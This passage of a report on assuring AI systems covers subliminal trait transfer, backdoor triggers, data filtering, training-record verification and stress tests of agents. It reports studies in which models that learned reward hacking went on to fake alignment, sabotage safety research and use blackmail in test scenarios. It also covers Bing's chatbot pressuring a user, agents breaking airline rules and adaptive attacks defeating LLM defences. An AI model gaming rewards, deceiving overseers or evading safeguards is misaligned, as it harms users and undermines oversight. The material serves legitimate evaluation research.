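An assessor who happened to open one of those corrupted documents would at least see that something was wrong with it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, an assessor could read every training example and find nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

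1. Instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists (10,000 of them in Nief and colleagues' experiments), without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. One proposed mechanism is that outputs are entangled inside the network, so making some numbers more likely also makes certain unrelated words more likely. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if training skips the numbers on which teacher and student would have made different predictions.

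Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is largely an artifact of one training method, LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model that uses relatively little compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded above the best rank and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

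The effect also depended on the standing instruction that came before each conversation. In one run, the researchers fine-tuned the student on numbers from a model that favoured wolves, using an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, 98 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with fewer than 1 per cent when it used the model's default instruction, which calls it Qwen.

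Nief and colleagues treat this as a sign of fragility, and it does look like an unreliable way to covertly pass traits into a model. It is less reassuring for an assessor, because someone who tested that student only with its normal instruction would have found nothing. Their title also claims more than they could test, because OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes models for customers, and nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA explains the results in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Many developers use LoRA, so a side effect of it can end up in real products.

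### Cheating that spreads

Reinforcement learning can introduce a fault that appears in none of the developer's examples. A model can get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model, for instance, may learn to end the program before the checks run. In a study from November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the damage could extend beyond bad code. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, their models also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

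Outsiders do not have Anthropic's training setup, so they have had to build their own. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and instructions that described ways to cheat. They ran the training five times and measured misconduct with 101 scenarios from an automated auditor and two longer scenarios. In one of the longer scenarios, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

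Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. A small change to the training prompt, saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, prevented most of this misconduct. The models still cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that never had. A log of how often each model cheated would not distinguish the models given this prompt from those that learned to cheat without it, so an assessor would need to see the exact instructions used in training.

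Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message earlier, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model had learned the idea by every behavioural measure. It described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related contexts and maintained it in debate. But after reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without the documents. An assessor who relied on interviews before the final stage of training would have predicted lower misconduct scores for the model trained on the documents.

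Other attempts have produced weaker or different results. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from telling the model that cheating was acceptable. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on demonstrations of reward hacking and found little or no wider misalignment in two Qwen models. The cause of these differences is unknown, as the studies vary in their models, exploits and tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) adds that most demonstrations of reward hacking rely on artificial help, such as prompting models to cheat or training them on many examples of cheating. Such demonstrations show that cheating can spread to other conduct, but provide little evidence of how often it would in ordinary development.

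### Leaving knowledge out

Knowing the training data can also support a reassuring claim. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse questions that draw on dangerous knowledge. The knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can typically recover it with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start.

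Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), after filtering out material related to biological weapons. A first filter flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they removed everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

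The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent. To reduce such shortcuts, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general abilities showed no loss.

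The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than the best earlier safeguards. After further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology, a leading safeguard of the older type quickly stopped working, but the filtered models showed no more of the removed knowledge than before. Deployers often fine-tune models on their own documents, so a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge is more likely to hold after deployment than a claim that it refuses to share it.

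Filtering facts out of a model's training data has limits as a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so a model with a search tool could get around the filter. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. They also concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands. The attacker's main obstacle may be finding good material to train on. These results come from small models that took multiple-choice tests, and strong resistance there doesn't rule out that a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

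Filtering pretraining data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other teams filtered out toxic text, some of their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any data.

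Adding text to the training data may improve a model's behaviour more than removing text does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and included extra synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well. The models' misalignment score fell from 45 to 9 per cent, and some of the improvement survived later training. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that models from all four pretraining mixtures Tice and colleagues tried showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning on a bad dataset, including those that had started with the lowest scores.

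### Predicting behaviour from the data

Even an assessor who had read the whole dataset could rarely predict how a language model trained on it would behave. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, trained on the same examples each time, became significantly misaligned with one random seed but not with the other. The starting model also matters, since the same code had a strong effect on some models and none on others.

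A model's internal activations may contain some of the information that tests miss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations that test questions produced before any narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. The method requires white-box access to the model as it was before fine-tuning, and researchers have so far tried it only on a phenomenon they already knew to look for.

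In most of these experiments, researchers put in the fault themselves, or set up training so that it was likely to appear, and then tested for it. An assessor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Separate experiments test whether auditors can find hidden behaviour without being told what it is.

The assessor can still use the data and the training signal to decide where to look. If a hospital's records come from patients who had already received treatment, the assessor can ask a doctor which groups got special care. If a developer fine-tuned a model under one standing instruction, the assessor can repeat the tests under that instruction. If the logs show that a model learned to cheat on its coding tasks, tests for sabotage and deception become much more urgent. All of this assumes that the records, which the developer usually writes, are complete and true.

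## How can claims about the training be checked?

The training record is everything that shows how a developer made a model, including documents, logs, data and code. It covers data provenance, meaning where each part of the training data came from and what the developer did to it. The checks that take the least work involve reading documents and comparing logs, while the strictest involve repeating part of the training.

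### What a useful record contains

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The questions cover the main sources of public, licensed and synthetic data, the instructions for people who write or label examples, the filtering methods, any parent models, and the stages and objectives of training. An assessor also needs the exact definition of the reward, the prompts used in training, the code versions, a list of known faults, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

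Here is an invented record for a language model that summarises hospital letters for family doctors.

| Part of the record | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | An open model with 8 billion weights; pretraining data unknown | What faults might the model have inherited? |
| Sources and licences | 60,000 letters from two city hospitals, under a contract that allows training | Will it work for a rural hospital? |
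| Synthetic data | 20,000 summaries by a larger commercial model | Whose mistakes might it repeat? |
| Filtering | A script deletes patients' names from every letter | Could it reveal a name? |
| Labellers | Twelve nurses chose between pairs of summaries, with instructions to prefer the shorter if both were accurate | What might it leave out? |
| Reward | A second model, which learned from the nurses' choices, scores each summary | How could it score well with a bad summary? |
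| Checkpoints and code | Weights every 500 steps, with the code version, data order and random seed | Can anyone repeat part of the training? |
| Known faults | The script crashed on 14 May, and 1,900 letters went into training with names in them | Did the developer follow its own rules? |

An assessor could plan several tests from this record. For instance, the nurses' instructions might have taught the model to leave out an allergy to be brief, so the assessor could check for such omissions. But the record has a large gap, because nobody can say what the parent model was trained on.

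The last entry shows how training can accidentally depart from a developer's rules. Suppose the developer found the crash because the script's log counted 58,100 letters and the training log counted 60,000. If nobody had compared the logs, the developer would have gone on claiming in good faith that the model had never been trained on a patient's name. Comparing the counts takes minutes, but it requires both logs and reveals only faults that change the count. If the script had read every letter but missed the misspelt names, the counts would have matched.

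### Reading the documents and asking the staff

Developers often summarise their records in standard documents. A datasheet contains answers to a list of questions about a dataset, such as who collected it and why, and a model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. An assessor can read both in an afternoon but learns only what the writers knew and chose to include. Wan and colleagues found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model. Six of the 13 companies they scored, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing information such as the model's size and architecture, or the models it derives from.

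Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the idea of assurance from accounting. They say an audit checks a company's records, while assurance also examines how people produced them. They wrote interview questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the system's users, and a rubric for judging the answers. Interviews can reveal what no document records, such as that labellers rushed and ignored their instructions, but they take longer than reading documents, and staff may forget or not be candid. Kim and colleagues have tried their method on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They assume that a better process leads to a better system, but do not show it.

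### Searching the data and tracing answers

An assessor with access to the training data can search it for specific phrases. Searches are quick once someone has indexed the text, though the index for a large language model's data takes a lot of storage. Test questions are among the most valuable things to look for. If a model saw them in training, its score may reflect memory rather than skill, and the statistical bounds on its failure rate no longer apply. According to Wan and colleagues, none of the 13 companies adequately discloses the overlap between training data and test questions.

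An exact search misses reworded or translated questions. A search for similar meanings catches more of them but also raises false alarms. Both require the assessor to know what to look for. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a single search for the trigger phrase would have found all 250 corrupted documents, but only an assessor who already knew the phrase could have run it.

Tracing starts from one of the model's answers instead. The software finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. If the hospital model gives a wrong drug dose, tracing might lead to a letter in which someone mistyped that dose. A match shows only that the model could have learned the words there. Common phrases match thousands of documents, and an answer worded differently from its source may match none, even if the model learned its content from a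 single page.

What the assessor really wants to know is how the answer would change if the developer had left out a particular document. Finding out exactly would mean training the model again without it, and then once more for every other document. Influence estimates approximate the result. Training on an example moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the model's error on it. Let g_z be the gradient for training example z, which is the direction in which the error on z rises fastest, and let η be the size of the step. Training on z then moves the weights by −ηg_z. If g_q is the gradient for the answer q, the error on q changes by approximately

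−η (g_q · g_z)

The product is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way. In that case, training on z also made q more likely.

Calculating a gradient for every training example takes about as much computing as one training pass through the dataset, so estimating influence only for a shortlist found by a search saves computing. The formula also covers only one training step and ignores how that step changed the effect of later ones. Even a perfect estimate might not help much. For the model that acquired a preference for cats after training on another model's numbers, the most influential examples would be harmless-looking lists of numbers.

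### Catching a false record

All these searches assume that the developer handed over the data it really used. A dishonest developer could train on one dataset and show the assessor a cleaner one. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) look for ways to detect this. They define a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a model.

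A verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that takes as much computation as the original, and small differences in hardware mean that two runs never end with exactly the same weights. Checking only a sample takes less. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that the developer record hashes of its data during training and let the verifier choose later which parts to check. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so the developer can't swap the data afterwards without detection.

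To check a segment of the training between two checkpoints, the verifier:

1. loads the weights from the first checkpoint;
2. trains on the data that the developer claims to have used next, in the same order and with the same settings;
3. measures how far the result is from the second checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

A small difference is normal hardware noise, and a large one means that something in the record is wrong.

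The compute needed depends on how many segments the verifier repeats. Choi and colleagues' main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and 18 segments, so repeating one segment would take about 6 per cent of the original training compute. Saving checkpoints more often shortens each segment and reduces the compute needed to repeat it. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer secretly changed the data in half of them. Repeating five segments at random takes 0.5 per cent of the run's compute and has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one changed segment. If the developer changed only ten segments, the verifier would have to repeat about 260, a quarter of the training, for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

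Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheaper test that covers every segment. A model does unusually well on text that it has just read, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure it for a passage d as

M(d) = average error on text kept out of training − error on d

If the record is true, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on the passage. This pattern appeared in GPT-2 and in other models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. Made-up checkpoints, such as averages of two real ones, did not show it. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way and checking its order would take about 1.3 per cent of the computation used for the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier repeats.

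An assessor without checkpoints can run a weaker test on the finished model by giving it the beginning of a document and checking whether it continues word for word. If the model reproduces a long, unusual passage, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that it was absent, because models can't reproduce most of their training text.

A dishonest developer might also construct a second dataset that would produce the same final weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset then changes both, so the developer cannot tailor each example to the weights the model will have when it trains on that example.

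The researchers tested the checks by cheating in several ways. The memorisation test consistently detected when they left out data that the record listed, even if it was only 5 per cent of a segment. Secret additions were harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't have. In one experiment, they added computer code equal to 5 per cent of a single segment's data. The memorisation test did not detect this, but the weights had moved suspiciously far during that segment, and repeating the segment's training revealed the difference.

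Choi and colleagues concede that their method misses small additions to the training data and so can't yet find hidden behaviours that someone has planted. A few hundred corrupted documents would probably get through. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples, so nobody can fix the data in advance. A verifier could presumably repeat a segment of the training from saved outputs and scores, but couldn't rule out that the developer had made them up to fit. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning is the stage in which models learn to cheat for a reward. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal rather than a guarantee, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) likewise found no method with a formal guarantee of security.

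The verifier also needs suitable hardware, the weights, the code and all the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which sketched a similar scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs, predicted that developers would refuse to reveal this information. Most developers currently publish far less.

### What developers disclose

Wan and colleagues' index from December 2025 covers models that were current that May, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, companies earned 31 per cent of the points for how they acquired their data. For the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages, they earned 15 per cent, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34 on everything that goes into making a model, including data, computing and methods. Only IBM named its licensed data sources, and only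 IBM released code that would let outsiders train the model.

The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. Part of this drop comes from a different set of companies and a harder test, in which 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also became more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs reported its training compute in 2024 but no longer does.

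Companies that publish a model's weights do not necessarily reveal the data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

The EU's AI Act is one of two recent laws that require some disclosure. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found five summaries to assess. Four passed, including one from the Swiss project Apertus that got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that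 these companies were taking advantage of the year's delay before the European Commission could enforce the rule.

That delay ended on 2 August 2026. Later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies. These companies had still published no detailed summary a year after the duty to do so began, and they had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. If their replies are inadequate, the office can carry out its own evaluation of a model.

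California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish "high-level" information about their training data. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) reports that the law is meant to help consumers compare systems and decide how much confidence to have in them. But Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and includes no compliance mechanism. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published statements by the deadline, in varying detail, while xAI sued the state. According to the business news site PYMNTS, companies have good reason to disclose as little as possible because the law accepts estimates, ranges and general descriptions.

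Even full compliance would provide only a small part of the record that assurance requires. An assessor can learn from a public summary what kinds of text a model was trained on, which helps in choosing tests. But the summary doesn't include checkpoints, logs or the data itself, so nobody outside the company can use the methods above to check whether it is true.

### Why developers keep their data secret

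Developers treat data and training methods as trade secrets because competitors could copy them. Wan and colleagues accept that competition encourages secrecy but doubt that it explains everything, because IBM earned every available point for disclosing what went into its model. IBM may have less to lose than a company at the frontier, though, since it sells mainly to businesses and estimates that an 8-billion-weight model in the same family cost about $10 million in total. Pointing to other companies' disclosures is more persuasive against xAI, whose lawsuit claims that AB 2013 threatens its trade secrets. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic published statements without apparently giving away anything valuable. But statements that reveal so little may not be much use to an assessor.

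Privacy can be a good reason to withhold training data, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a description of the data. Anthropic acknowledges that text from the internet may contain personal information, so publishing a whole dataset could expose people without their consent. A datasheet can describe where the text came from and how the developer filtered it without revealing anyone's personal details.

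Much of this conflict disappears if the developer shows the record only to an independent auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues want, much as companies already show their accounts to financial auditors. Choi and colleagues suggest that verifiers could run their checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Before then, the developer would share only hashes.

Copyright is harder to deal with. Wan and colleagues note that lawsuits discourage developers from revealing their data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. An assessor needs to know exactly where the data came from and when the developer copied it, and a copyright holder preparing a lawsuit would want the same information. A developer that fears being sued therefore has a reason to keep even its internal records vague.

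## How does the system behave under stress?

A training record helps an assessor guess where the system is likely to fail, but only tests can show how the finished system behaves there. A stress test uses conditions harder than those in the operational profile, so its failure rate doesn't predict the failure rate in service. Assessors use it to find conditions the system can't handle, and to measure how close those are to the conditions the system will meet.

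Those conditions can change after testing. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, describes some ordinary causes. A vision system whose training data included no freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold, and dirt on a sensor or an update to the sensor's software can slowly change the images it sends. AI models can't reliably detect that an input is unlike their training data, so the deployer may get no warning.

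Stress can come from changed or degraded inputs, people who want the system to fail, long or repeated work, and conflicts between the system's instructions, goals and limits. Each source needs its own kind of test.

### Changed and degraded inputs

Engineers usually call a system robust if small changes in its input do not cause large changes in its output. *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable* (Tarraf, 2019) gives the example of a slightly modified stop sign that people still read correctly but an image classifier mistook for a speed limit sign. But an assessor also needs to know whether the output changes when it should. To test both, the tester takes questions with known answers, changes one thing about each, and decides in advance whether the right answer should change. The tester then compares the system's answers with those expectations.

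In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind at Microsoft on multiple-choice medical questions that pair a short case description with images such as scans or photographs of skin. They began by removing the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5's score fell from 81 to 68 per cent and the older GPT-4o's from 67 to 37 per cent. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5's score fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. A model can apparently answer most of the *JAMA* questions without the images.

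They then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-5 did much better than that with no image at all:

| Version of the 175 questions | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a different order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

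The last row shows that the particular set of options had been helping GPT-5 answer without the image, perhaps because it had seen the questions in training or because some diagnoses are more often the right answer. When the researchers removed the familiar wrong options, it did no better than chance without the image. With the image, the same change made the questions much easier.

The effect of reordering is weaker evidence. The drop from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent is ten questions out of 175, and the rise in the other column is eight. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of shortcuts and the rise as possibly random variation. The drop appeared in every model they tested, which favours their interpretation, but repeating the test with several different orders would have settled the question.

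In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81 to 48 per cent. They acknowledge that some of the new images may simply have been harder to read.

GPT-5 gained nearly 29 points from images on the 175 questions, so these results do not show that the models are useless with images. They do show that the headline score alone is not evidence that a model reads scans. Anyone claiming that it does should also report the score without images, because only the difference between the two supports the claim. Without images, GPT-4o got only 3.4 per cent of the 175 questions right, far below chance, because it mostly refused to answer. Refusing would be right in a clinic, so the tester has to decide before the test whether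 a refusal counts as a failure.

Rewording the instructions is a gentler change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks. They had GPT-4o reword each task's instructions in five ways, keeping the meaning but including the kinds of typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. They then divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means rewording did not reduce accuracy.

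Most of the leading models lost little performance on customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on open-ended research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. An agent that slightly misreads a research question can start with the wrong search and build on its results. A deployer therefore can't assume that robustness measured on one kind of task applies to another.

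The same researchers also made the agents' tools fail, with timeouts, server errors and garbled replies. Most agents scored close to 1, and the researchers conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully. However, the test was mild. The testing software injected a fault into 20 per cent of calls, but according to the published code it then retried each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent, before passing the error on. Only about one fault in ten would reach the agent, so it would see roughly 2 per cent of its calls fail. The high scores are therefore evidence only of how agents handle tools that fail that rarely.

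### Hostile inputs

The simplest way to test a system against attackers is to collect attacks that people have used before and count how many still work. Developers like this method because it needs few resources and lets them compare one version with the next. But it overstates how well a defence will hold. Developers may have trained the system on the same or similar attacks. People devised the attacks for other systems, so none was designed to exploit this one's particular weaknesses. And a real attacker can look at what the system did, change the attack and try again.

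The 3/n bound shows how much the last point matters. If a defence blocks all 1,000 attacks in a collection, the bound implies that fewer than 0.3 per cent of attacks of that sort would succeed. Even if the true figure is 0.1 per cent, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then use the successful attack repeatedly or publish it. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

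*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to each defence got past twelve recent defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

In a better test, an independent team that knows how the defence works tries to break it. The assessor sets the team's goal, its limits on time and attempts, and its access to the system, then records how much effort the first success took. After the developer repairs the weakness, the team starts again. If the team fails, the assessor can claim that this much effort by people with these skills was not enough to break the defence. This is a weaker claim than a failure rate, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

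Even a skilled team is unlikely to guess a trigger phrase that someone has planted through corrupted training data, and the National Academies call testing every possible trigger intractable. They recommend keeping attackers away from the data and the model, and adding a monitor that checks for drops in performance while the system runs. Testers can check the monitor by simulating an attack that makes the model fail and seeing whether the monitor detects it. They don't need to know the real trigger, but the test covers only attacks that change performance enough for the monitor to detect.

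### Length, load and repeated runs

Many tests consist of one question and one answer. In use, a conversation may run to a hundred messages and an agent may take hundreds of steps, and problems can build up along the way. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 preview of its Bing chatbot, whose personality drifted in long conversations. It expressed feelings for users, became hostile, and tried to convince one user to leave his wife. Tests with short conversations would have missed this. Microsoft responded by setting an explicit limit on conversation length.

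To test whether a system's behaviour drifts during a long conversation, an assessor can make the same request at the start, after 10 messages and after 100, and compare the answers. The messages in between should resemble real use, including corrections, changes of subject and arguments, because polite questions alone are an easier test.

Long tasks are harder because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't undo a mistake, it completes 90 per cent of 10-step tasks, 61 per cent of 50-step tasks and 13 per cent of 200-step tasks. Real agents do notice and repair some of their mistakes, but an unnoticed mistake can also make later steps worse. So nobody can calculate the success rate on 200-step tasks from tests on 10-step tasks, and a claim about long tasks needs tests on long tasks.

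Running the same task several times can reveal another weakness, inconsistency. Imagine two agents that both succeed 60 per cent of the time. Agent A always succeeds on 60 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while Agent B has a 60 per cent chance of success on every task. If both do each task five times, A succeeds all five times on 60 per cent of the tasks, and B on only about 8 per cent. A deployer can find out which tasks A fails at and give them to people, but B may fail at any task. Neither running each task once nor averaging the results of many runs can distinguish the two agents.

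Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random choice of words wherever the models allowed it, and still saw frozen models produce different outcomes between runs. They attribute this to small rounding differences and to server load, since a server that handles many requests together may do the arithmetic in a different order. A difference in one word can then lead an agent to take different actions. Server load can therefore change what a model does as well as how long it takes, so an assessor should repeat some tests at busy times.

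### Scoring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University turned these ideas into twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an airline's agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

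They group the measures into four scores between 0 and 1, which they designed to be independent of accuracy:

- Consistency is how similar repeated runs of a task are in their outcome, in the actions taken and in cost. For outcomes, if p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for a task is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when the researchers reword the task, change the format of the data or make tools fail.
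- Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rates its confidence c from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that is 90 per cent confident and fails loses 0.81 for that task.
- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule, multiplied by the average severity of those violations.

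Rabanser and colleagues average the first three to get the overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time but deletes a database the other 1 per cent should not get a high score.

The university publishes each model's scores on web pages such as *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The models date from March 2024, December 2025 and April 2026.

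| Score on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed four out of five tasks but scored as high as GPT-5.5 on robustness, because rewording and faults hardly reduced its low success rate. High robustness is therefore useful only in a system that already does the job well.

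Across the 15 models, newer ones improved much more on some scores than on others, and least on consistency. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The rise from 0.80 to 0.84 in the table appears to reflect a difference of only one task. The plan was to run every task five times, but the published decimals fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, which would mean that GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five.

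Most models already scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults and format changes, at least in these mild tests. Robustness to rewording varied more and improved modestly in the latest models.

Predictability combines two abilities, and newer models have reliably improved at only one of them. They are better calibrated, meaning that they succeed on closer to 80 per cent of the tasks they rate at 80 per cent confidence. But their confidence scores are not reliably better at separating successes from failures. On τ-bench this separation has generally improved, while on GAIA it has barely changed and is worse in some of the newest models. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the most accurate agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but its confidence is higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure only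 54 per cent of the time. A deployer who had a person check the low-confidence answers would catch few of the mistakes.

Recent models break far fewer rules, but a safety score of 0.96 can be misleading. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6 per cent of its customer-service runs, and its score is high only because the score multiplies the violation rate by severity. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 such conversations a day could expect about 64 violations. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

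Overall, reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Its *Agent: GPT-5.5* page lists the model's consistency on GAIA as 0.61.

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks. Below that level, two agents with equal accuracy can be very different to work with, as Agents A and B are. This reply is convincing, although it has less force for a narrow task on which accuracy is close to 100 per cent. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue that even then a benchmark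 is worth keeping, because researchers can still use it to study reliability, shortcuts and performance on unfamiliar inputs.

The evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools on each, and relies on GPT-4o to judge whether the agents broke rules. The researchers also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA in a file on the same computer or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark, and they closed these routes for the final version of the test.

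### Conflicts between instructions, goals and limits

To test how an agent behaves when its goal conflicts with a rule, the tester gives it a goal that it can reach only by breaking the rule, then runs the same situation without the conflict. Without this comparison, the tester can't tell whether the conflict caused the behaviour.

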